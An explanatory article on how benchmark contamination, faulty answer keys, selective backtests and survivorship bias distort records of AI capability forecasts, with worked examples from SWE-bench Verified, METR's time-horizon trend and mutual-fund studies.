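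Training on paraphrased test questions is harder to detect than training on the original wording. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used results from models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Models trained on the original wording scored an average of 18.7 points higher on the originals than on paraphrases. Models trained on the paraphrases showed no such advantage, so this comparison could not detect their training, but they scored 33.4 points higher on the paraphrases than on newly written questions of the same kind.

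A developer can also raise a model's score without training it on the test questions themselves, by training it on near copies or tuning it to the test's format and grading. The skill the model learns this way may be narrow. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an earlier experiment on 89 coding tasks with slightly altered requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may be harder, which would explain some of the drop.

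Kimi also showed signs of having seen hidden tests. One task was to write a harmony in the style of Bach. It did not specify vocal ranges, yet the model listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. On another benchmark, the model stated what appeared to be hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor.

### Faulty answer keys

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) treats wrong answer keys and contamination as separate reasons to retire a test. It cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions, and 57% of the virology questions examined, contain errors.

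If each of those errors caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 93.5% on MMLU. A forecast of 96% would then seem too high, even though the model could not have answered any better. A model that had memorised the faulty key could score 100%, so a score well above 93.5% is a sign of contamination.

### Freshly written twins

The most direct check is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) presents the classic example, GSM1k, which closely matches GSM8K. People wrote its 1,205 problems without help from language models, and the researchers initially kept the problems private.

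A fair comparison needs two equally difficult tests, so Zhang and colleagues matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. They then checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- People working for 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test may be slightly easier.
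- Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both.

The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on the new test than on GSM8K. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop.

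Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models had also seen GSM8K but could do the arithmetic anyway. Their evidence is that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. If they are right, contamination matters most for problems at the edge of a model's ability, so the leading models' good result on school arithmetic in 2024 is weak evidence about their scores on much harder tests.

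### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it cannot see. OpenAI published the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

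The first is faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that it didn't include.

If those 82 tasks were impossible to solve honestly, no score could exceed 83.6%. Yet *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score measured by the testing company Vals AI had reached 97% by September 2026. A model with that score fails only 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. The reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some of these, and a model can sometimes guess what a test requires. A model may also remember the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter missing from the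 description, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered it from the release notes of Django, a popular web framework.

The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fixes or exact details of the task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID number. So the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this exposure added to their scores.

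Solutions can also leak through the task itself, not only through contamination. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check of the original SWE-bench in which 32.67% of successful fixes involved a solution given in the task's text or comments. This kind of leak inflates a score even if the model has never seen the task before.

Two later studies do estimate the inflation from contamination. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that a model probably had not seen. They first tested whether the model could complete distinctive snippets from a project, as a sign that the project was in its training data. They then counted a task as clean if the official fix was no longer in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. The table gives each model's best result on all 500 tasks and on the clean ones.

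| Model | All tasks (%) | Clean tasks (%) | Drop (points) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 22.4 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 47.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 | 29.4 |
| Claude 3.5 (June 2024) | 62.8 | 51.8 | 11.0 | 17.6 |
| Claude 4 (May 2025) | 76.8 | 70.1 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 71.8 | 64.4 | 7.4 | 10.3 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise the relative drop, which shrank to between 5% and 10% for models released from May 2025 on. But signed errors are measured in points, and GPT-5's drop in points is nearly as large as GPT-4's.

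Part of the drop occurs because the clean tasks are harder on average. Tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours make up 8% of the whole test but 14% of GPT-5's clean tasks. If we apply its success rates on clean tasks to the original mix of difficulties, GPT-5 scores 67.7%, and the drop shrinks from 7.4 points to 4.1. With only 149 clean tasks, a difference of that size could be chance. But some "clean" fixes may have been in older copies of the code that the model trained on, in which case the true inflation is larger.

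In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks but disguised the projects by rewording the descriptions, renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting parts of it. They checked that the programs still behaved the same. Scores fell from 44.6% to 36.2% for GPT-5.1, from 46.8% to 35.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell by 14.4 points, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

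New names alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the descriptions lowered scores by at most two. This is harder to interpret because a programmer who knows Django well is better at fixing it, and would also slow down if somebody renamed everything in it. Some of the lost points therefore reflect useful knowledge of popular software rather than memory of the test.

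To check that the disguise had not simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues also tried it on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them, or 19 tasks, both with and without the disguise. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and random variation could mask a drop that small.

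The gap between 46.8% on the old tasks and 17.27% on the new ones also doesn't measure contamination, because nobody matched the two sets for difficulty. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM1k. Testing a model only on problems newer than the model rules out leaked answers, but the scores are comparable with the old ones only if the problems are equally hard.

### Evidence that inflation is small

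Recent leading models have clearly been exposed to many public tests. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) checks whether models can reproduce parts of a test item that nobody could deduce from the rest, such as the exact wording of a wrong option. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced such parts much more often for existing benchmarks than for newly generated questions. But a model can recognise a question without scoring any higher on it, so the disagreement is about how much this exposure raises scores.

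Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found no clear inflation of scores on AIME 2025, a demanding mathematics exam held in February 2025. Models released before the exam can't have trained on its questions, but later models could have. The researchers predicted each leading model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older test, and checked whether the later models did better than predicted.

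They did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15, with 90 results). Zhang, Jin and colleagues find no clear sign of inflation, though they cannot rule out a modest amount. The comparison would also miss inflation that raised later models' scores on both tests equally. None of the four base models in the leakage experiment reproduced a complete problem from MATH-500, which is some evidence that it is a fair basis for comparison.

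Xiao and Cheng found that models ranked in nearly the same order on original benchmark questions as on paraphrased or newly written ones. They compared 47 public models, mostly from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 era, on four benchmarks. Rankings on the original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was 0.972. Only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an unusual advantage on the original questions in both comparisons.

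This supports forecasts of which model will lead, but not of how high it will score. If contamination adds ten points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same but every signed error is ten points too high. Xiao and Cheng say their method cannot detect contamination that all models share equally.

The studies conflict less than they seem to. Inflation looks small for leading models on mathematics, is probably several points on SWE-bench Verified, and may be larger for a few open models. An auditor therefore can't subtract the same amount from every score. Neither study of SWE-bench Verified includes a model that scores near 97%, so the inflation in the latest results is unknown.

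### Public and private tests

Serious contamination might make benchmarks with public questions saturate sooner than private ones. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to reveal even a large effect. Suppose the true saturation rate for private benchmarks were 24%, half the 48% for the whole sample. There would still be about a one in four chance that at least two of the four were saturated, which would make private benchmarks look no less saturated than the rest.

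Saturation also differs from inflation. The saturation index measures the gap between the top five models, so it stays the same if leaked questions raise all five scores by ten points. If only the best model has seen the questions, the gap widens and the benchmark looks less saturated. The finding is a good reason not to rely on secrecy to keep a test useful, since developers can train for a private test once they know what kind of questions it contains. But it does not show that public scores are free of contamination.

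### Scoring each forecast twice

Suppose one forecaster predicted a top score of 80% on a public test, and another gave a 30% chance that the top score would reach 85%. The reported top score is 88%, but the same model gets only 78% on a new, equally difficult version.

| | Reported score | Fresh equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 88% | 78% |
| Signed error of the 80% forecast | +8 | −2 |
| Did the score reach 85%? | Yes | No |
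| Squared error of the 30% forecast | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The first forecaster underestimated the reported score but slightly overestimated the ability. Removing contamination always lowers the signed error (the score minus the forecast), but it can make a forecast look worse. The survey forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was already 7.1 points too high, so using a clean score would increase the error.

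A contaminated result should still count for a question about reported scores, unless the question's rules exclude such results. The forecaster agreed to predict the reported score, and could have allowed for leaks and for developers tuning their models to the test. Replacing the outcome afterwards would penalise someone who correctly expected a high score for those reasons.

The second score shows how well the forecast served as a guide to ability. An auditor can produce both as follows:

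1. Score every forecast as written, using the outcome that its rules call for.
2. Choose a clean measure before calculating any new errors. A matched fresh test is best, followed by problems newer than the model, and then altered versions of the old questions.
3. Compare the difficulty of the old and new tests, using people or models that cannot have seen either.
4. Score each forecast again on the clean measure and publish both results, with a margin of error for the second.

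The third step can change the answer. If models that had never seen the old test also scored three points lower on the fresh one, three of the ten lost points came from the fresh test being harder. The clean outcome becomes 81%, and the signed error is +1 instead of −2. With 500 questions, the margin of error from sampling alone would be about ±3.6 points, so neither error would be large enough to show that the forecast was wrong about ability.

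The auditor should also run the fresh test on the model that held the record when the forecast was made. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that contamination can make progress on a benchmark diverge from progress in the underlying skill, but this depends on whether contamination inflated the old and new models' scores by different amounts. Suppose the old record was 60% and the forecast was 80%, a gain of 20 points. The new model scores 88% on the benchmark and 78% on the fresh test. If the old model scores 50% on the fresh test, the gain on that test is 28 points, the same as on the benchmark, and the forecaster underestimated progress on both. If the old model scores 60% on the fresh test, the gain on that test is only 18 points, and the forecaster slightly overestimated it.

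Many forecasts will have no clean score, because people write fresh versions mostly for famous tests they already suspect of contamination. Suppose a record has 40 forecasts with a mean signed error of +6, and only ten have clean scores. If those ten have a mean error of +3 on the reported scores and −1 on the clean scores, the difference is four points, and it applies only to those ten. Comparing the clean error of −1 with the full record's +6 would give seven points, but that gap also reflects differences between the ten forecasts and the other 30.

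## Testing forecasting methods on past data

An analyst who doesn't want to wait years for new outcomes can test a forecasting method on old ones. In a backtest, the analyst hides the later part of a data series, uses the method to predict it from the earlier part, and compares the prediction with what happened. Suppose the top score on a benchmark was 20% in 2020, 30% in 2021, 45% in 2022, 60% in 2023 and 68% in 2024, and the method assumes that the average yearly gain will continue. With data up to 2022, the average gain is 12.5 points, so the method predicts 57.5% for 2023 and 70% for 2024. The errors (actual minus predicted) are +2.5 and −2 points. The analyst then adds the 2023 score and repeats the test. The average gain is now 13.3 points, so the method predicts 73.3% for 2024, an error of −5.3 points.

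A backtest is fair only if nothing from the hidden years affects it, but those years often affect the choice of what to test. A benchmark that people abandoned after two results has too little data for a backtest. Analysts tend to publish the methods that fitted well, and they usually test famous trends, which became famous because they continued.

### Technologies that stopped improving

Research on technology costs shows this clearly, because one well-known study, *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), lists the cases it excluded. The study tested a general version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Its method calculates the average yearly change in the logarithm of a product's cost over the previous five years and assumes that this change will continue. Using a five-year window allowed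 Farmer and Lafond to make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

If each year's random shock is independent of the others, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/*m*

The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from estimating the trend on only *m* years of data. With *m* = 5, the formula gives 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 30 for a ten-year forecast. The typical error scales with the square root of these values, so it is five times as large after ten years. The real errors were larger than the formula predicts but grew at about the predicted rate.

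Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and tested the method on 53. They dropped the other 13, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn, because their full price histories showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster in the past could not have applied this rule, since it depends on later prices. Suppose a product's cost fell by 10% a year for five years and then rose back to its original level over the next five. At the halfway point, the method would have predicted a final cost of 35% of the original, which is too low by a factor of nearly three. The rule would remove this product, and therefore this error, from the test.

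Nuclear power is the most awkward omission. It entered commercial use in 1956, two years before the first practical use of solar cells. By 2013 the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times as expensive. Farmer and Lafond mention that experts underestimated US nuclear costs by a factor of about three for several decades. They checked whether their results depended on the choice of technologies by repeatedly removing a random half of the 53 technologies they kept, but none of the resulting samples included any of the 13 they had left out.

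The filter is defensible for a study of technologies that improve, and anyone can redo the test because the excluded cases are in the paper. On forecasts of more than 11 years, costs tended to fall somewhat less than predicted. The filter probably understates that gap, because it leaves out technologies that stopped improving.

### How many AI tasks follow a smooth curve

Developers of language models often want to predict a large model's score on a task from the results of small ones. They measure each small model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and fit a curve relating loss to the task score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) followed a smooth, predictable curve. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, got worse as loss fell,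 or were too noisy or flat to show a usable trend.

This is the strongest evidence of how many cases a record of successful predictions might leave out. Someone who looked at all 46 curves and published only the 18 smooth ones could claim that the method always works.

The 39% comes from the tasks in one study and is not a general success rate for AI forecasts. Some irregular results may be due to the range of models tested. In a second set of experiments, the reading test BoolQ showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar, while the earlier study covered a wider range of losses and showed a clearer trend. Results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and then fell in the earlier study but followed a clean trend in the second. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices, so an analyst who tries several set-ups has several chances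 to find a smooth curve.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that a careful choice of metric removes some, but not all, of the irregularity. It also cites evidence that loss tracks ability well if all the models learn from the same data. Forecasters of the best public models can't rely on that, because they compare models from companies that train on different data.

Averaging over many tasks also makes scores easier to predict. In 2024 David Owen studied how scores on BIG-Bench depend on training compute, adjusted for models trained on more data than their size calls for. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) summarises his result: the combined score was predictable, but scores on individual tasks were not. If predictions for 100 tasks have independent errors of about 20 points each, the error in their average is about 2 points.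 Real errors are correlated, so averaging helps less than that. Owen's result supports forecasts of a broad average but gives little support to a forecast about one task, especially if the forecaster chose the task because its past scores looked smooth. The method is also hard to extend to today's models because developers of closed models rarely disclose how much compute they used.

### OpenAI's advance prediction for GPT-4

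OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that the company registered before it knew the outcome. While GPT-4 was still in training, OpenAI predicted its results on HumanEval's 164 programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It used the relationship

−(average of log pass rate) = α × *C*^(−*k*)

where *C* is training compute, the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and α and *k* are constants fitted to the small models.

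In an invented example, a model with one ten-thousandth of the final compute passes 2% of the time on every problem in a group, and one with a thousandth passes 10%. The left side of the equation is 3.91 for the smaller model and 2.30 for the larger, so ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.59. Three more tenfold increases reach the final compute and bring the left side down to 0.47, which gives a predicted pass rate of about 63%. If the smaller model had passed 3% instead of 2%, the prediction would be 52%.

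The method fails if a small model never solves a problem, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty for small models. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one the report plots. OpenAI says its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

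OpenAI grouped the problems by the small models' performance and did not use GPT-4's own results to choose which ones to leave out. Excluding the hardest problems was therefore not cherry-picking in the usual sense, but those are the problems on which a new ability would come as a surprise. They make up 9% of the test, so even perfect predictions for the rest would leave the total score uncertain by nine points.

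HumanEval is also the only benchmark for which the report describes such a prediction. OpenAI gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task that remains hard to predict. Earlier models had got worse at it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating it would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

### Forecasts of agent benchmarks

Pimpale and colleagues backtested six ways of predicting the best score on a benchmark from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two predict the score directly. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve. That measure is either the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers, or a single factor that summarises the model's scores on several benchmarks.

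Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next. They then added that group to the data and repeated the process. The table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points.

| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
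|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

They published the results of all six methods and chose the second-best, from release date through Elo, because the data it needs are public for almost all leading models. In February 2025 they used it to forecast scores on two benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. They predicted that in January 2026 the best publicly known systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench.

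The top scores at the end of 2025 were 80.9% and 82%, so the extrapolation's signed errors were −6.1 and +16 points. The median forecasts in the AI Digest survey had errors of −7.1 and +20 points. The extrapolation was slightly closer on both benchmarks, but two results are not enough to show that it is the better method. Its root-mean-square error was 12.1 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest.

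The real forecast was likely to have a larger error than the backtest. The backtest included no agent benchmarks and left out models without an Elo rating. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the real forecast was for eleven months ahead. The method also didn't account for models that reason at length before they answer, which were new at the time. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this might make their forecasts too low, which happened on Cybench but not on SWE-bench Verified.

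They also estimated when scores would reach certain levels, with a best guess of March 2026 for 90% on SWE-bench Verified. The record passed 90% between the start of that year and September, when it stood at 97%, so the guess was off by six months at most. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, their 95% interval for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide will probably contain the outcome but is of little use for planning.

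### METR's time-horizon trend

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), mostly at METR, proposed a trend that does not depend on a single benchmark's ceiling. METR timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% success. Using 170 tasks and 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In a kind of reverse backtest, they also found that the trend from 2023 to 2025, measured without the shortest tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019.

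The original forecast was that, if the trend continued, models would reach tasks that take a person a month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. It is too early to check that forecast, but the trend also implies shorter-term ones. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes in METR's original data, and the trend implied one doubling by November, to 188 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, had a measured horizon of 289 minutes. Progress was apparently faster than forecast, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that result alone is also compatible with the original trend.

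Changing the tasks also changes the trend. METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates for GPT-4 went down and those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 went up. METR attributes this partly to having no rigid criteria for choosing tasks. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes on the new set, about five doublings short of a 167-hour working month. Horizons would reach that length in early 2028 at the old rate, but in September 2027 at the new one.

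Some omissions make progress look slower. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule of excluding models above that level when fitting the trend. This removes unreliable measurements, but it also removes the models that improved most. METR added the warning in May 2026, along with its result for Claude Mythos Preview. Starting from o3's 121 minutes on the new tasks, the originally forecast doubling every seven months would not reach 16 hours until January 2027. If METR added the warning because models had already reached 16 hours, progress had been much faster than forecast.

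METR's list of models is also incomplete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions against treating the list as a full record of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a measurement.

Even the human times have some survivorship bias, because METR averages only the successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts makes models' horizons 28% to 47% longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon. However, ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the growth rate.

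A tenfold increase in METR's time horizon may be harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 2025 and 2026 results show no slowdown, although one reason to expect it was that GPT-4's successors crossed the easier 3-to-30-minute range in the years that set the trend.

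The most important omission may be work that no program can grade. All the original tasks had automatic scoring, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, though their performance on these improved at a similar rate. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), examines work that is hard to grade more directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend has therefore been a good, if conservative, guide to software tasks with a clear measure of success, but its record is much weaker evidence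 of when AI will be able to choose a research direction.

### When the forecaster is an AI

Researchers also backtest AI systems that forecast world events. Here the hidden outcomes can leak into the test more directly, because the forecaster may already have read about them. Questions that resolved early are one such leak, and Paleka and colleagues describe several others:

- Some researchers write test questions from old news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that nobody would have asked over 90% of the questions in one such dataset before the event. An example is whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. Even simple classifiers answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes/no questions correctly.
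- A company that closes in early 2025 gets little news coverage afterwards, so questions about its revenue later that year never enter the test.
- Search engines let later knowledge through. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only with COVID-19.
- A model's official knowledge cutoff can be wrong. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a meeting in November once its instructions said that the cutoff was later, though it might have guessed.

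Most of these leaks make AI forecasters look better than they are. An AI can also match human forecasters by copying their predictions, which are often online. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says nobody has established whether the top systems on one leaderboard forecast independently or just combine market prices. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the question is fair.

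Live tournaments remove the leaks because nobody knows the answers yet. Paleka and colleagues cite studies from 2024 that relied on past questions and suggested that AI could already rival human forecasters. However, in four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, Metaculus found that a team of professional forecasters beat the best bots by 8.9 to 20 points per question. Chance could explain only the smallest of those leads.

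The gap then almost closed. In another Metaculus tournament, which ran from January to April 2026 with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, the professionals led the ten best bots by only 1.25 points per question. The 95% interval runs from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. AI forecasters have clearly improved, but the claims from 2024 were premature. Live tests also select their questions, and because every question in this tournament resolved by May 2026, it is weak evidence about forecasts of AI progress years ahead.

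### Allowing for luck

Paleka and colleagues also point out that a reckless forecaster is more likely to top a ranking than a careful one. If many questions depend on one election, a forecaster can assume a winner and answer them all accordingly. This fails about half the time and produces an outstanding score the other half.

Guessing alone can also produce a perfect record. Suppose 100 people each guess the answers to five questions with even odds. Each person has a (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of getting all five right. The chance that nobody does is (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 4%, so there is a 96% chance of at least one perfect record. On average there will be about three. It would take eleven questions to bring the chance that anyone has a perfect record below 5%.

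This assumes that people guess independently. If all 100 copy the same guesses, there is only a 3% chance that anyone has a perfect record, but if one person does, all 100 do. Their records would look like overwhelming evidence of skill, although they all come from a single lucky set of guesses.

The same arithmetic applies to forecasting methods. If a useless method has a probability *p* of doing as well as the best one did, and an analyst tried *k* independent methods, the chance that at least one useless method would do that well is

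1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A result that would occur by luck once in 100 tries has an 18% chance of turning up among 20 useless methods. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold by the number of methods, so the best of 20 would need a *p* below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. This is too strict if the methods are small variations on one curve, because they succeed and fail together. In that case, the analyst can instead simulate many data series that contain no real trend, run every method on each, and count how often the best result is at least as good as the best result on the real data.

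Picking the method that did best in a backtest also makes its error look too small. If six methods each have a true error of 10 points, and luck moves each backtest result up or down by about 2 points, the best of the six will show an error of about 7.5 on average. To correct for this, an analyst can choose the method on one period and test it once on a later one, as finance researchers do when they check whether last year's best funds do well again. The January 2026 forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues were a test of this kind. If the analyst adjusts the method after seeing the later results, the adjusted method has to be tested on another new period.

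All of this requires knowing how many methods the analyst tried, and failed attempts often go unpublished. An auditor can instead calculate how many useless methods it would take to explain the result by chance. For a one-in-100 result, 69 independent useless methods would make it more likely than not that at least one did that well, and an analyst with a computer can try that many in an afternoon.

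## How finance measures the effect of missing funds

A mutual fund pools money from many investors and publishes its returns while it operates, so researchers can look up the returns of funds that no longer exist. Failed forecasting methods usually leave no such record. Estimates of survivorship bias are therefore more precise for mutual funds than for AI forecasts.

Fund companies tend to close funds with poor returns or merge them into better ones, so a database of the funds that exist today lacks many of the worst results. Swedroe gives an example in *How Survivorship Biases Happen*. Stock funds returned an average of 13.4% in 1986, according to figures from the time. By 1996, 24% of those funds had disappeared, and the average 1986 return of the rest was 14.7%. The bias formula implies that the missing funds returned about 1.3 / 0.24 = 5.4 points less than the survivors that year.

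### Following the funds that disappeared

In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) followed the US stock funds that existed at the end of 1976, whether or not the funds survived. When a fund merged into another, they used the terms of the merger to calculate its return.

Alpha, a measure of fund performance, is the part of a fund's return that broad market movements do not explain. *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 2001) reports that 42 of the 188 larger funds in the cohort had merged by the end of 1993. Those 42 had an average alpha of −2.88% a year, against −0.13% for the survivors. Multiplying the share of funds that merged by the difference in alpha gives a bias of about 0.6 percentage points a year (42/188 × 2.75).

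Small funds disappeared more often than large ones, with 83 of 154 gone. If the small funds that disappeared did as badly as the large ones that did, the bias for all 342 funds is about 1.0 percentage point. The 1996 estimate was 0.9. The average fund's true alpha is about −0.7%, so counting only survivors can make it look positive.

Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, used a larger set of 2,071 US stock funds that operated at some time between 1962 and 1995. By the end, 725 had disappeared, and their returns had trailed the survivors' by about 4 percentage points a year. They reconstructed every sample that someone could have compiled during the period, such as the five years to 1972 or the ten years to 1985. For each, they measured the bias as the average return of the funds still operating at the end minus the average for all funds. It was 0.07 points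 a year in one-year samples, 0.37 in five-year samples, 0.66 in ten-year samples and about 1 point in samples of more than 15 years.

More recent data give a similar result. Dimensional's *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* puts the median alpha of US stock funds from 1991 to 2020 at −0.84% a year for survivors and −1.44% for all funds, a bias of 0.60 percentage points.

### Why the bias grows with time

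The loss of more funds in longer samples does not by itself explain why the annual bias grows. Carhart and colleagues prove that if funds close after a single bad year, the annual bias is the same for samples of any length. A longer sample is missing more funds, but those funds also had more acceptable years before the bad one, so their average return is closer to the survivors'.

The bias usually grows if companies judge funds over several years, as US companies seem to do. Suppose 400 funds have no skill, and each gains or loses 10 points relative to the market every year with even odds. The company closes any fund that loses two years in a row. After one year no fund has closed, and the average is correctly zero. After two years 100 funds have closed. Of the 300 that remain, 200 gained in the first year and 100 lost, so their first-year average is now +3.3 points, and their second-year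 average is the same.

The first-year average rose because a bad first year contributed to some funds closing a year later. In any sample, returns from the last few years have not yet had their full effect on closures. Those years carry less weight in a longer sample, so the bias grows quickly at first and then levels off. If forecasters give up after several misses, a list of their records will also look better and better for some years after the forecasts came due.

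### How closures can imitate skill

Investors also want to know whether funds that did well will do well again. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann, Ibbotson and Ross, 1992) showed that fund closures can make performance look persistent even when no manager has any skill. This happens only when some funds take more risk than others.

A hypothetical company runs 200 funds whose managers have no skill. Every year, 100 cautious funds each beat or trail the market by 2 percentage points, and 100 risky funds each beat or trail it by 10. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the company closes any fund that trails the market by 10 points.

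1. In the first year, 50 risky funds gain 10 points and 50 lose 10. The losers close. The cautious funds split evenly between +2 and −2, and all survive.
2. In the second year, 25 of the 50 remaining risky funds gain 10 points again. The other 25 lose 10 and close.
3. A database compiled at the end of the second year contains the 100 cautious funds and the 25 risky funds that gained twice.

| First-year result | Funds at the start | Average second-year result, all funds still open | Funds left in the database | Their average second-year result |
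|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 50 | 0 | 25 | +10 |
| +2 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| −2 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| −10 | 50 | closed | 0 | none |

With the missing funds included, the funds that gained in the first year averaged zero in the second. In the database, which leaves those funds out, the 75 first-year winners gained another 3.3 points on average in the second year, while the 50 losers averaged zero. Anyone who studied only the funds in the database would conclude that past winners are worth buying.

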